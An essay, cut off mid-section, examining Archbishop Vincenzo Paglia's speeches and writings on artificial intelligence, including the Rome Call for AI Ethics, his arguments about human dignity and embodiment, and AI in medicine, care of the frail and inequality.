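# Vincenzo Paglia's speeches on artificial intelligence, human dignity and the common good

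## Who Paglia is and how he came to speak about AI

Vincenzo Paglia is an Italian Catholic archbishop who headed the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican body for bioethics, from 2016 to 2025. Under him the Academy, which had long worked on questions such as abortion, euthanasia and palliative care, took up robotics and then artificial intelligence. In February 2020 he signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary set of principles, together with Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and the Italian government. In his speeches and writing on AI since then, he has made much the same argument, that the technology has to serve each person and the whole human family, and that companies and governments have to agree on rules for it while there is still time.

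Pope John Paul II founded the Academy in 1994. Paglia's years leading it were an "often tumultuous period", according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo appoints new head at divided Pontifical Academy for Life* (2025). He offered his resignation at 75, as canon law requires, but Pope Francis asked him to stay on, as Wooden reports in *Pope names priest president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*. He reached the mandatory retirement age of 80 in April 2025. On 27 May 2025 the Academy announced that Pope Leo XIV had chosen Renzo Pegoraro as its new president. Pegoraro, a priest and bioethicist with a medical degree, had been the Academy's chancellor, in effect its second-in-command, since 2011.

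### From robots to algorithms

The papal mandate for Paglia's work on technology is *Humana Communitas*, a letter Francis sent him in January 2019 for the Academy's twenty-fifth anniversary (Francis, 2019). Most of the letter concerns fraternity and the weakening sense of a shared humanity, and one of its thirteen numbered sections covers technology. In that section, Francis asked the Academy to study "emergent" and "convergent" technologies, among which he listed information technology, biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that they allow deep interventions in living organisms and increasingly expose the human body to market forces. He wanted the Academy to work out how to put them at the service of the person. He did not mention artificial intelligence by name.

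Paglia groups emerging and converging technologies a little differently, as digital technology, biotechnology, nanotechnology and cognitive science. He names them together because each strengthens the others. For example, Paglia (2021) writes in *Tecnologie digitali ed etica* that algorithms let researchers plan changes to the genome that nobody could have designed before, and that the study of the brain inspires the neural networks on which much of AI runs.

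The Academy had started before the letter arrived. At the *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020), held in February of that year, Paglia told reporters that it had turned in 2017 to the protection of human life in the technological era. Its general assembly in February 2019 was about "roboethics", the ethics of robotics, with an emphasis on health. The Japanese scientist Hiroshi Ishiguro spoke there and made a lasting impression on Paglia. Speaking to Galeazzi (2026), in *Sento l'urgenza di un nuovo umanesimo contro Thiel e Musk*, Paglia recalled Ishiguro telling a bewildered audience that ours is the last organic generation and that the next will be inorganic, perhaps made of lithium.

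A year later, the assembly of 26 and 27 February 2020 took up AI under the title "The 'good' algorithm? Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Law, Health". Paglia presented it as a continuation of the work on robots. He added that "those directly concerned", by which he meant the technology companies, had also invited the Academy to deal with these issues.

### The visit from Microsoft

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, visited Paglia in Rome in 2019. Paglia has told the story several times, and the best-known version is in his interview with Rociola (2024) in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. Smith asked whether the Church could support his company's work at the frontier of technology. He said that Microsoft had about 50,000 engineers at its headquarters in Redmond, and that none of them clearly understood where the machine's action ends and the human's begins. Paglia introduced him to Pope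 Francis, and they discussed the education of young people and the risks of AI, especially disinformation. The Rome Call followed the next year, and Paglia dates the Pope's interest in AI from that moment.

Paglia gave an earlier version with a different emphasis in *Progress Becomes Development When It Is Governed By Ethical Choices*, an interview with Maniscalco (2020) days before the signing. He says Smith complained that engineers are "condemned" to bring out a new product every week, and wanted the Academy to accompany the company in its work rather than merely hold a conference with the Vatican. This version does not mention the 50,000 engineers. In a February 2025 interview with Vatican media, carried by Periódico Avenida (2025), Paglia called his visitor "the successor of Bill Gates" and said he was worried by developments both positive and terrible.

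In every version, the company approached the Academy with an ethical worry. The figure and the remark about the boundary are one man's recollection, five years later, of a private conversation, and should carry no more weight than that. But they do explain why Paglia so often returns to the line between people and machines.

He also acknowledged Microsoft's self-interest, telling Maniscalco that Microsoft and IBM knew their businesses were at risk without clarity on moral questions. He gave Smith's example of facial recognition, which competitors can also develop, so they will all "fall into an abyss" unless they all accept common rules. Paglia saw that people might suspect the companies of seeking an endorsement, but he answered that he trusted Smith and that the Academy kept its full freedom. He also thought staying away would be worse. When industry broke up the peasant economy in the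 nineteenth century, the Church felt bound to enter the world of work with new thinking, and he believed it had to do the same now. He said that someone who stays outside can make rules and even learn the jargon, but nobody will listen. He even called it sinful to stay out when one could take part.

There are two accounts of how the Academy came to study AI. In one, Francis asked for it in his letter. In the other, which Paglia gave to Maniscalco, the Academy began "not on our own initiative" but at the request of a multinational. The two are broadly compatible, since the letter introduced the general field and the visit supplied the particular subject. But Paglia volunteered the corporate origin, and any judgement of the Rome Call has to consider it.

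### The Rome Call

Five parties signed on 28 February 2020: Paglia for the Academy, Smith for Microsoft, executive vice president John Kelly III for IBM, director-general Qu Dongyu for the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) of the United Nations, and minister for technological innovation Paola Pisano for the Italian government. David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, attended and spoke in support but did not sign. Fortune (2020) reported that day that Facebook, Google and Amazon were "notably absent", and anticipated the common complaint that nobody can enforce such charters.

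The text of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) runs to a few pages and has three chapters.

The chapter on ethics starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and requires technical progress to include every human being, aim at the good of humankind and of each person, and care for the planet. It also requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The chapter on education calls for new curricula across the humanities, science and technology, for lifelong learning, and for offline services for the elderly during the transition. The third chapter is titled "Rights" in English, though Paglia usually calls it the chapter on law. It proposes a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic and purpose of an algorithm that makes decisions, and encourages new regulation for high-risk technologies such as facial recognition.

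Six principles close the document:

- **Transparency:** AI systems must in principle be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit and develop.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and deploy AI must do so responsibly and openly.
- **Impartiality:** nobody should create or act on bias, for the sake of fairness and human dignity.
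- **Reliability:** AI systems must work dependably.
- **Security and privacy:** AI systems must work securely and respect the privacy of their users.

These principles are short and leave room for interpretation. Explainability is required only "in principle", a large qualification when the most efficient algorithms are the ones people understand least, as the theologian Paolo Benanti pointed out at the same press conference. The Rome Call website now interprets two of the principles more strictly. It says AI systems must be "understandable to all" and replaces responsibility with accountability, meaning that someone must always answer for what a machine does. Paglia conceded in his 2021 article that putting the principles into practice is not automatic and needs constant attention.

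Paglia told reporters that the Call "is not an official text of the Academy" but a document of shared commitments that the Academy had proposed. It is therefore not Church teaching, and a company that signs it does not accept any doctrine by doing so. In 2021 he said the Call was based on human rights because people of different cultures and religions can find common ground in them, even if they disagree about what rights ultimately rest on. Five years after the signing, he said that the Holy See promotes the Call but that it belongs to those who sign it.

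Paglia and Smith described signing the Rome Call differently. In a statement on the Call's website, Paglia writes that signatories take on a real engagement "in terms of costs and industrial commitment" for their products. Smith's statement on the same page welcomes an important step in promoting a conversation about technology and humanity. The text of the Call, which sets no tests or deadlines, is compatible with both readings.

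Paglia always wanted more signatories to the Rome Call. *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms* (Piccione, 2023) reports a March 2023 speech in which he told journalists that representatives of the Abu Dhabi Peace Forum and of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interreligious dialogue had joined on 10 January. The rectors of 200 Latin American universities signed in September 2023, and sixteen more signatories, from several world religions, followed at Hiroshima in July 2024. Cisco and the Church of England had also joined by early 2025. Under Pegoraro, the chipmaker Qualcomm signed in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce signed later. The latest step listed on the Rome Call website is a cooperation agreement of 16 November 2026 between the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace.

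### The words he uses

Paglia's vocabulary comes mostly from *Catholic social doctrine*, the Church's body of teaching on society, which is built on dignity, justice, solidarity and subsidiarity. Its modern form goes back to Pope Leo XIII and the industrial conflicts of the nineteenth century, which is why Paglia so readily draws a comparison with the factory age. The doctrine still frames the Vatican's thinking on AI. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), the encyclical by the present pope, Leo XIV, on the human person in the time of AI, devotes its second chapter to the doctrine's foundations and principles.

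*Human dignity* is the worth every person has by being human, which no ability, usefulness or score can raise or lower. In *Humana Communitas*, Francis quotes a Vatican letter on palliative care to explain that this dignity comes from God and remains even when a person loses their health, social role and control over their body. The Rome Call takes the term from a secular source, the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Paglia draws on either the religious or the secular account, depending on his audience.

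In Catholic teaching, the *common good* is the set of social conditions that let all people and groups flourish. It is not the sum of private gains, so a technology could make a country richer on average and still damage the common good.

*Subsidiarity* is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well, with higher levels in support. Paglia applied it to AI in his speech at the signing, *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life* (Paglia, 2020). He warned against giving "doctrinal or authoritarian power" to either government or private business. He wanted people with different skills to share the oversight of a technology at every stage, starting with the choice of which projects to fund.

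*Algor-ethics* means the ethical development of algorithms from design onwards. Its opposite is *algocracy*, rule by algorithms that their makers no longer control. In his 2021 article, Paglia credits the pairing to Benanti, a Franciscan friar and member of the Academy, and the book he cites, published in 2018, already has both words in its subtitle. Some reports nevertheless present the pairing as Paglia's own. For example, the Italian original of the Maniscalco interview, on OFCS.Report, opens with him saying that if there is "algocrazia" there must also be "algoretica".

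Benanti and Paglia mean slightly different things by it. At the press conference Benanti asked for a way to make judgements of good and bad computable, with ethical principles written in a language that machines can use. Paglia talks about which people and institutions take part when a company chooses, designs and sells a system. A firm could do much of what Benanti asks by hiring the right engineers, but Paglia's version would require it to share control.

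### Where his words are

Paglia makes his case in press conferences, speeches, interviews and newspaper articles, and much of it is repetition. His fullest academic statement is the 2021 article in an Italian journal of education, in which he argues from the difference between people and computing machines. He announced a book in June 2024 and presented it in Rome in March 2025 as *L'algoritmo della vita* ("The Algorithm of Life"). According to Prima Pagina News, *Libri* (2025), he called AI "a magnificent tool with unlimited possibilities of application" at that event and said that religions too had a duty to ask about the future of humanity. A later book, *La vita e l'attesa* ("Life and Waiting"), is about old age, death and what may follow, and touches on technological promises of immortality.

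Paglia (2024) published an article on AI and peace in the Italian Catholic daily *Avvenire* on 3 January 2024. He backs Francis's request for a binding international treaty and discusses the uses of AI in war, diplomacy, medicine and environmental protection.

Paglia's website, vincenzopaglia.it, republishes many of his speeches and interviews alongside texts by other people, including papal addresses, so authorship needs checking. On 28 February 2020 he delivered two speeches, his own and one that the Vatican labels as prepared by Francis and read by Paglia, *Incontro con i partecipanti alla plenaria della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2020). The two overlap closely. A line about ensuring competent and shared oversight of how humans and machines interact appears in the Pope's address, in Paglia's own speech that day and, without quotation marks, in an article Paglia published a year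 later. Perhaps the same people helped to draft all three.

Paglia himself has confused the occasion of a papal quotation at least once. In the *Avvenire* article, he quotes Francis as saying at the signing of the Rome Call that the name "artificial intelligence" may mislead. His 2021 article attributes that passage to the Pope's address to the robotics assembly, a year before the signing.

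## Why the person comes before the machine

In most of his speeches, Paglia assumes that people matter more than machines, but in his 2021 article he argues for it, roughly as follows. Describing machines in human terms misleads people. Machines have no body, so they can imitate the appearance of thinking without doing what a person does. Yet they are more than tools, because they shape their users, mostly without the users noticing. This influence cuts short personal judgement, which is part of human dignity. Weakness and limits are part of human life, so nobody should try to engineer them all away.

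Some parts of this are much stronger than others, and the conclusion does not need all of them.

### Words and bodies

Paglia starts from three earlier shocks to human self-understanding. Copernicus removed the earth from the centre of the planetary system, Darwin put humans in the same evolutionary chain as other animals, and Freud found that people do not fully control their own minds. Paglia thinks digital technology now requires another rethinking, because it blurs the lines between the real and the virtual and between the human, the mechanical and the natural. He describes an increasingly accepted view, which he takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that a human being is an "inforg", an informational organism living among other natural and artificial agents that also process information. If that were the whole truth, a person and a computer would differ only in degree.

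Everyday language already pushes people towards that conclusion when they talk about robots that have perceptual experiences or systems that make decisions. Paglia objects to using such words casually in ethics, because they bring in ideas that distort reality. He considers even the term "artificial intelligence" dangerously ambiguous, but he admits that it would be hard to replace and asks only that people remain critical of it.

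Paglia supports this point by quoting the *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, which Francis gave to the Academy on 25 February 2019. Francis argues that automatic functions remain different in kind from human knowing and acting, and that this difference can make them socially dangerous. As I read the passage, the danger is that people will hastily credit machines with human abilities.

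The body matters most to Paglia. He describes AI devices as computing machines that handle abstract streams of data. When one produces something that would take intelligence in a person, observers assume it is intelligent and overlook the very different process behind it. He calls the result an imitation of appearances. He thinks sensors and motors do not change this, because a robot's algorithms still reduce a few aspects of reality to numerical codes and leave out countless others that human senses pick up. For him, human intelligence is inseparable from desire, which comes from living in a body. He cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that brain and body together make the mind possible. By March 2023 he was putting it more strongly. Piccione quotes him telling journalists that machines do not really listen or respond to people, because "they do not even know we exist".

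Functionalists would disagree. They hold that a thought or a desire is any state that responds to certain inputs, interacts with other mental states and leads to certain kinds of behaviour, whatever it is made of. If they are right, it does not matter that a machine reaches its answer by a different route. The remark about numerical codes also adds little to the argument, since human eyes and nerves leave out most of the world around them too and turn the rest into electrical signals.

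*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, gives an official Catholic answer to this question. It has an authority that Paglia's speeches lack. Two Vatican departments issued it, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. Vatican News counts it as part of the Pope's magisterium, his official teaching.

The Vatican argues that "intelligence" means a faculty of the whole person when applied to people, but the performance of tasks when applied to AI. The Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, therefore leaves out emotions, creativity, and moral and religious sensibility. This is a fair criticism of the test, but a functionalist can respond by asking for a longer one.

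Paglia's remark about desire suggests a better reply to the functionalists. Suppose they are right that a thought is whatever does a certain job. Part of the job of human thinking is to look after a body that gets hungry, feels pain and will die, and this is much of why anything matters to people. A system that writes well about hunger has nothing at stake, so it is not doing the same job, even if its sentences are identical to a person's. But this difference depends on how engineers build machines, and somebody might build one with needs of its own, so the reply does not establish the permanent difference Paglia wants.

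Catholic doctrine also limits how far Paglia can base his argument on the body. The Vatican note describes human intelligence as a reflection of the divine intelligence that created the world, and God did not need a body to create it. A Catholic therefore cannot say that intelligence requires a body, only that human intelligence is bodily and that whatever machines have is something else.

### How devices shape their users

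Paglia's next argument applies whatever machines are like inside. He writes that AI devices are "much more than tools" because they shape the world and people's consciences. He describes a loop in which the device responds to what users do, its responses steer what they do next, and their behaviour then feeds and refines the device. On a video platform, for example, each clip someone watches to the end helps to select the next one, and after a while it is hard to tell how much the selection reflects the viewer's taste and how much it has shaped it. The loop works because users go along with it without realising. Paglia thinks people now adapt to the device far more than it adapts to them, and that it even moulds them into users who count as "worthy" and "free" to use it.

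Paglia connects this to dignity through judgement. When a system filters and ranks the options, it displaces the person's own weighing of them, which he calls a fundamental expression of dignity. The word "expression" matters because, if no ability can raise or lower human dignity, people who follow a recommendation keep their dignity but lose the chance to exercise it. He also sees a paradox in free-market thinking, which puts self-determination first but ends up taking away other people's capacity to decide freely, and eventually one's own.

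This seems to me the most original part of the article.

Paglia also offers little evidence for this loop, relying here on the critics Éric Sadin and Shoshana Zuboff. In the 2023 speech that Piccione reports, he recommended Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism, which argues that companies gather knowledge about people but don't use it for their benefit. Both critics offer interpretations of an industry, and the article does not measure how far people adapt to devices or devices to people. The loop is plausible, but users do ignore recommendations and abandon platforms, and Paglia has not shown that it is as tight as he claims.

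### The club

Paglia has also made a comparison that is hard to reconcile with this argument. In June 2024 Rociola asked him about machines that seem to outperform people in intellect, the quality people consider most their own. Paglia answered that AI is a human product like the club, which people could use to hunt or to kill someone. AI carries a greater risk, he said, but "the logic is always the same". He held the same view in August 2026, saying in Sky TG24's interview *Monsignor Paglia* (2026) that AI remains a tool and that the real problem is how people use it.

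But AI, unlike a club, can learn its user's habits and change what the user wants. The difference also matters in practice. In 2021 Paglia explicitly denied that educating users is enough, though it would be most of the solution if the only problem were how people use AI. Even in the interview with Rociola, he says the technology touches the core of human freedom and that people can be manipulated.

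Francis drew the opposite contrast the next day in his speech to the G7 leaders, *Discorso Papa G7* (2024). He said that a simple tool such as a knife is under its user's control, whereas AI can adapt to its task by itself and, if designed to, make choices independently of people. Paglia had made a similar point in 2023, when he told journalists that AI is unique because it can act on its own.

The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. The club comparison is about responsibility, because people make these systems and have to answer for what the systems do. The argument about conditioning is about influence. The Vatican note separates the two more carefully. It classes AI as "a tool, not a person", but it also denies that technology is neutral, since products reflect the worldview of those who develop, own and regulate them. Pope Leo XIV has maintained this view.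 The Assumptionists, a Catholic religious order, quote his 2026 encyclical as warning that AI "cannot be considered morally neutral". Paglia would do better to use the club comparison only when discussing responsibility.

### The last organic generation

Paglia ends the article by calling for ways of life that do not aim to remove every vulnerability in pursuit of an illusory perfection. He believes that theology can help people see limits and passivity as part of their relationships with one another, and not only as obstacles to overcome. He is not praising suffering, since he distinguishes differences that nobody wants, such as social deprivation or a lack of education, from differences that people live by, such as their family, religion and work. He thinks it dangerous to confuse the two.

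His slogan for the alternative is that people should humanise technology instead of technologising the human. It comes from the passage by Francis that he quotes in the article, which is about the habit of crediting machines with human abilities. Paglia has since extended it to attempts to rebuild the human body and escape death, both when he spoke to Vatican News in February 2025 and when he spoke to Galeazzi in April 2026.

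Paglia's standard example is Hiroshi Ishiguro's remark about the last organic generation. Ishiguro directs a robotics laboratory at Osaka University and is known for the Geminoid, an android copy of himself (Agenzia SIR, *PRESENT FUTURE /4*, 2019). Paglia repeated the remark at a press conference in February 2023 (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference to present the results of the 28th General Assembly*, 2023).

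Copestake's BBC report on the 2019 workshop, *How Pope Francis could shape the future of robotics*, gives a rather different impression. It quotes Ishiguro as saying that the ultimate aim of human evolution is immortality, through replacing flesh and bones with inorganic material. If something happened to the planet or the Sun, he said, people would have to live in space, and he asked which material would serve them better there. But he was describing a time 10,000 years away, when people would no longer be recognisable as flesh and blood. The phrase about the last organic generation does not appear in the report. Ishiguro may well have said both things, but Paglia's version turns speculation about the remote future into something that could happen to people's grandchildren.

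Paglia told Copestake that this was "a terrible dream". He said that body and soul cannot be divided, that people love, embrace and communicate through the body, and that we risk forgetting that "we are creatures, not creators". In 2025 he gave Vatican News a more theological reply. Christians believe that the Word, God's self-expression, became flesh in Jesus, and "it did not become an avatar". If God took on a human body, the body cannot be just a container for the mind.

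For a Christian that is a powerful reason to value the body. It does not fully answer Ishiguro, though, because he wanted a more durable body rather than none at all. To answer him, Paglia has to defend flesh in particular, with its weakness and mortality, so the argument about limits matters more here than the argument about embodiment.

In the April 2026 interview with Galeazzi, Paglia applied that argument to Silicon Valley and criticized transhumanism, the view that technology should carry people beyond their biological limits, including ageing and death. He quoted Elon Musk's opinion that semi-immortality is an easily solvable problem because ageing works like a program that people could change. He described Peter Thiel, the founder of the data company Palantir, as rebelling against the inevitability of death. He also drew on the writer Schiavone, who expects people increasingly to decide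 when and how they die and, in the more distant future, whether they die at all. In Schiavone's account, likeness to God is no longer where human beings start but something they achieve for themselves. Paglia saw a real risk of disfiguring life. He said he wanted neither to block technology nor to leave it to itself.

The difficulty is that medicine also fights biological limits, and Catholic hospitals have long tried to cure diseases. In the same answer, Paglia listed Mark Zuckerberg's promise of 3 billion over ten years for medical programmes to cure, prevent and manage all diseases by the end of the century. Paglia told Galeazzi that people are born not simply to go along with life but to transform it and make it better for everyone, a view that a transhumanist could fully share.

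So he needs to distinguish care from enhancement, a subject he also took up in July 2026 on Radio Radicale's *Puntini sull'AI*. The line is hard to draw device by device. Another speaker at the 2023 press conference pointed out that a brain-computer interface can let a paralysed patient communicate and can also enhance a healthy person's mind. Paglia's distinction between unwanted differences and those people live by helps, but it does not settle the case of ageing, which causes disease and is also part of the normal course of life. His best argument is that people who need one another learn to care for one another. Leo XIV makes the same argument in his encyclical, where, as the National Catholic Reporter explains, finitude opens people to God and to others. This is a good reason to distrust the dream of needing nobody, but less of a reason to refuse another twenty healthy years.

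### If machines can reason

Machines can now do things that once seemed to require a person. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

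This is awkward for the Vatican note, which denies that AI has "the ability to think" and lists surprising insights among the strengths of human intelligence. A crucial suggestion in a proof of this importance looks a lot like a surprising insight. Paglia's defenders can reasonably answer that a bodiless calculator ought to do well at mathematics. But that answer concedes something, because the note also follows a long tradition that distinguishes humans from other animals by their capacity for abstraction, which is no longer much use for distinguishing them from machines.

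None of this diminishes human dignity if dignity is what Paglia and the Vatican take it to be. According to the note, a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, and it remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering. None of them could have contributed to the proof, and it does not change their worth. Paglia would be unwise to rest dignity on something machines cannot do, because any ability demanding enough to exclude every machine would probably exclude some people too.

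The Vatican worries that comparing human and artificial intelligence too closely will lead people to value one another by the work they can do. That could happen, but it does not follow from functionalism about the mind. Someone can believe that a machine thinks and still believe that a patient in a coma has full human worth.

Paglia's main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the claim that machines only imitate thought. His argument about judgement gets stronger as AI improves, because the more often a system is right, the more effort it takes to keep exercising one's own judgement instead of handing decisions to it.

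He does need some other ground for dignity. The note bases it on the belief that God created human beings in his image. Paglia offers human rights as common ground to people who do not share that belief, but agreement on rights does not explain why being human should confer a special worth. Leo XIV openly bases his own answer on Christian faith. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the faith's most original contribution to the discussion is the conviction that human beings always transcend their achievements, their data profiles and "any possible technical simulation". His reason is that they "are called to a fullness of life", which assumes a God who calls them and so may not persuade readers without that faith.

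## AI in medicine, care of the frail, work and inequality

Paglia praises AI most readily when he talks about medicine. On 4 October 2022, at the World Innovation Summit for Health in Doha, Qatar, he presented the Rome Call to a panel on Islamic ethics and AI. *The role of AI in Healthcare* (Rome Call for AI Ethics, 2022) quotes him as saying that AI can lead to "scarcely believable improvements in the medical arts", and that people should be both proud and grateful. He then said medicine needs two things to keep putting people first. The first was justice, meaning the best possible treatment for everyone, not only for those who can pay. The second was "anthropology", a philosophical account of what human beings are, which in practice meant that technology should not come between doctor and patient.

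In early 2020 Paglia told Ofcs.report that he favoured the "enormous and extraordinary" possibilities for treatment, but drew a line between learning in order to cure and learning in order to create. His 2024 *Avvenire* article listed medical uses of AI: finding patterns in data that help with diagnosis, developing new drugs and tailoring treatment to the individual.

There is now good evidence for the first of these. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, researchers randomly assigned each woman's mammogram either to radiologists working with AI or to the usual two radiologists without it. The software scored each scan for risk and sent most to one radiologist instead of two. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of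 the cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died. Still, this large randomised study of ordinary screening supports Paglia's gratitude better than anything he cited.

### Treatment for everyone

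The Swedish result does not show whether Paglia's condition of justice will be met. Sweden offers breast screening to all women in the eligible age range, so the trial could not show what happens where patients have to pay. One encouraging interim result was a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. A country with few radiologists could gain a lot from that if it can also afford the scanners, the software and treatment for the women diagnosed.

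In Doha, Paglia asked for the best treatment for "each individual, and each disease". Covering each disease is harder than it looks, because AI systems learn from past cases and have the fewest to learn from when a disease is rare or the patients seldom see a doctor. A lower price would not fix that. Somebody would have to collect the missing data, probably at a loss.

Paglia made the same demand about biomedicine in general in March 2025, when he told a press conference for a Vatican summit on longevity that new discoveries should improve life for everyone, whatever their income. At the same event, the Nobel-winning chemist Venkatraman Ramakrishnan observed that rich countries often get medical advances first and that these reach poor countries only very slowly, according to CNA's *Archbishop Paglia* (2025).

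Paglia said that people must work to make a treatment possible for everyone, though he did not say who should pay. He did not ask anyone to hold it back until all could have it, which leaves room for a period of unequal access as long as somebody is trying to end it. His position can therefore accommodate a possible objection, that early, wealthy buyers pay to develop things that later become cheap, and that insisting on equal access from the first day would delay treatment for everybody.

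### Between doctor and patient

Paglia's second worry in Doha was that technology "inserts itself" between doctor and patient and sometimes controls their relationship completely. He proposed AI that puts the person at the centre, which in health care means both "AI that is centered on the patient" and "AI that is centered on the physician".

The two halves of Paglia's phrase exclude different uses of AI. One excludes software that gives patients accurate diagnoses but reduces the doctor to someone who clicks "confirm". The other excludes software that saves doctors time by turning patients into a row of risk scores that nobody discusses with them. A program that writes up the consultation, so that the doctor can look at the patient instead of the screen, might satisfy both.

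He had put the point more absolutely in February 2019, when he told Conti (2019) in an interview for *Corriere della Sera* that no machine could ever take the place of the relationship between doctor and patient. He also accepted that some instruments are now precise and reliable enough to take over evaluations and decisions that people used to make. His claim is therefore about the relationship, not accuracy. The Swedish trial does not challenge it, especially since women at a routine screening do not usually meet the radiologist who reads their scan.

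The harder case for him is a patient who has no doctor. Someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest clinic may have no alternative to a machine. His two conditions then conflict, because justice seems to favour giving that person the software now, while his view of the medical relationship makes it a poor substitute for a doctor. He could consistently say that the software is better than nothing and that the person is still owed a doctor. But a government that has supplied the software may feel less pressure to supply the doctor.

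At the February 2020 press conference, Paglia said that health care activity was increasingly "broken down into multiple elements" that are hard to trace to any one person's control or will. In his view, important decisions now come partly from people and partly from a series of algorithms, which makes it harder to foresee their effects and to say who is responsible.

Suppose a scan shows an early cancer and nobody acts on it. One company chose the training data for the AI program that read the scan, another adapted the program, the hospital set the alert threshold, and a radiologist with a long queue trusted the low score. Each may have done a reasonable job, but the patient has still suffered harm and has nobody obvious to complain to.

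Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of bioengineering who spoke beside Paglia that day, had a simpler answer. She said that medicine is a human prerogative and that AI must not be used to reduce the doctor's responsibility. This at least tells the patient who is responsible, but it is hard on doctors if they have to answer for a system they cannot check. Paglia preferred shared oversight at every stage, which he had called for at the signing of the Rome Call. His 2021 article also cited a manifesto in which Engineers Without Borders asks engineers to take responsibility for the social side of their work. That would probably prevent some mistakes, but it does not settle who answers for the rest.

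Carrozza's answer also assumes that doctors stay skilled enough to catch the machine's errors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced software that points out possible growths in the bowel during an examination. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

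The study was observational and short, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. If the drop is real, it is relevant to Paglia's argument that devices weaken people's own judgement, for which he offered little evidence, and to the question of responsibility. It does not show that doctors became more distant from their patients. A hospital could also argue that fading skills do no harm as long as the software is always on. The Swedish results give that argument some support, but it no longer holds if the software stops working.

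In the 2021 article, Paglia warned against being seduced by the more precise, efficient or cheap performance of a single task while losing sight of the whole. The two studies, which came later, are a fair illustration of his warning.

### The human nurse

In the same article, Paglia asks whether a patient will be able to choose a human nurse, giving up some efficiency in exchange for humanity, or whether the health system will offer a robot or nothing. He also asks how society will protect people who refuse a device because it does not fit their idea of human relationships. Both questions concern whether people will become freer to refuse the technology as its benefits grow, or face more pressure to accept it as it becomes more powerful.

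He leaves all of these as questions, though the answers he hopes for are clear. The example is good because he grants the robot its advantage. He supposes that it works well and asks whether people may still say no.

Patients could lose this freedom without anyone forbidding it. If most of them accept the robot, hospitals will hire fewer nurses, human nurses will become scarce and expensive, and soon only the rich will be able to insist on one. In Doha, Paglia worried that only the lucky few would get the machines, but in this case the poor might be left with only machines to care for them.

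The weak point is the phrase about giving up some efficiency, because it matters who loses by it. If I accept a slower recovery in return for human company, I bear the loss, and the hospital should need a very good reason to refuse me. But on a short-staffed ward, a nurse who sits with me may have to leave another patient waiting in pain, and then my choice conflicts with justice, Paglia's own first condition. So he has a strong case for a right to refuse the robot and a weaker one for an unlimited right to a nurse.

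Some patients would prefer a machine to a human carer. A person who needs help with washing or using the toilet may find a machine less humiliating than a stranger. Paglia himself told Conti that machines help some elderly people and people with serious disabilities to look after themselves. A rule that protected only the preference for human carers would ignore patients who prefer machines.

His article suggests settling such conflicts through "intermediate social bodies", organisations between the individual and the state that would represent users at every stage of a technology's development. For a hospital, these might be patients' associations and nurses' unions, with a say before the hospital buys robots and cuts staff, because a patient who asks for a nurse after that has little real choice. He told Ofcs.report that such bodies still exist but are "liquefying", so his solution depends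 on institutions he thought were already weakening.

Paglia's remarks on old age in March 2025 help to explain why he cares about the nurse. The longevity summit was not about AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the "Vatican Longevity Summit"* (2025) reproduces his prepared remarks, which do not mention AI. He called the quality of old age the "litmus test" of how civilised a nation is, and said the aim was to live better, not just longer. Pope Francis had come home the day before, after 38 days in hospital. Paglia told reporters that frailty is part of old age and should not be driven out "like the devil", and that people needed to escape "an overly functionalist mindset".

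He was using "functionalism" to mean the habit of valuing people by what they can do, not the philosophical theory. The same mistake can be made about nursing. A robot that turns, washes and medicates patients faster than a human would be a better nurse if those tasks were the whole job, but it leaves some of the work undone if nursing also includes keeping a frail person company.

His defence of the elderly has a flaw, though. In the prepared remarks he said that they are not a burden but a valuable resource, because of their experience and wisdom. That is true of many, but someone with advanced dementia may no longer have either to offer, and on Paglia's own account of dignity that person is owed just as much. Only his remark about frailty still applies to them.

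### Data, bias and hunger

Speaking about inequality, Paglia told Ofcs.report that economic growth was supposed to raise the ocean liner and the little boat together, but some liners rose much higher while some little boats nearly sank. He expected large collections of data to make inequality worse, calling data the new oil and saying that whoever held it could destroy you. He said facial recognition would replace the division between rich and poor with one between "absolute tyrants and absolute subjects".

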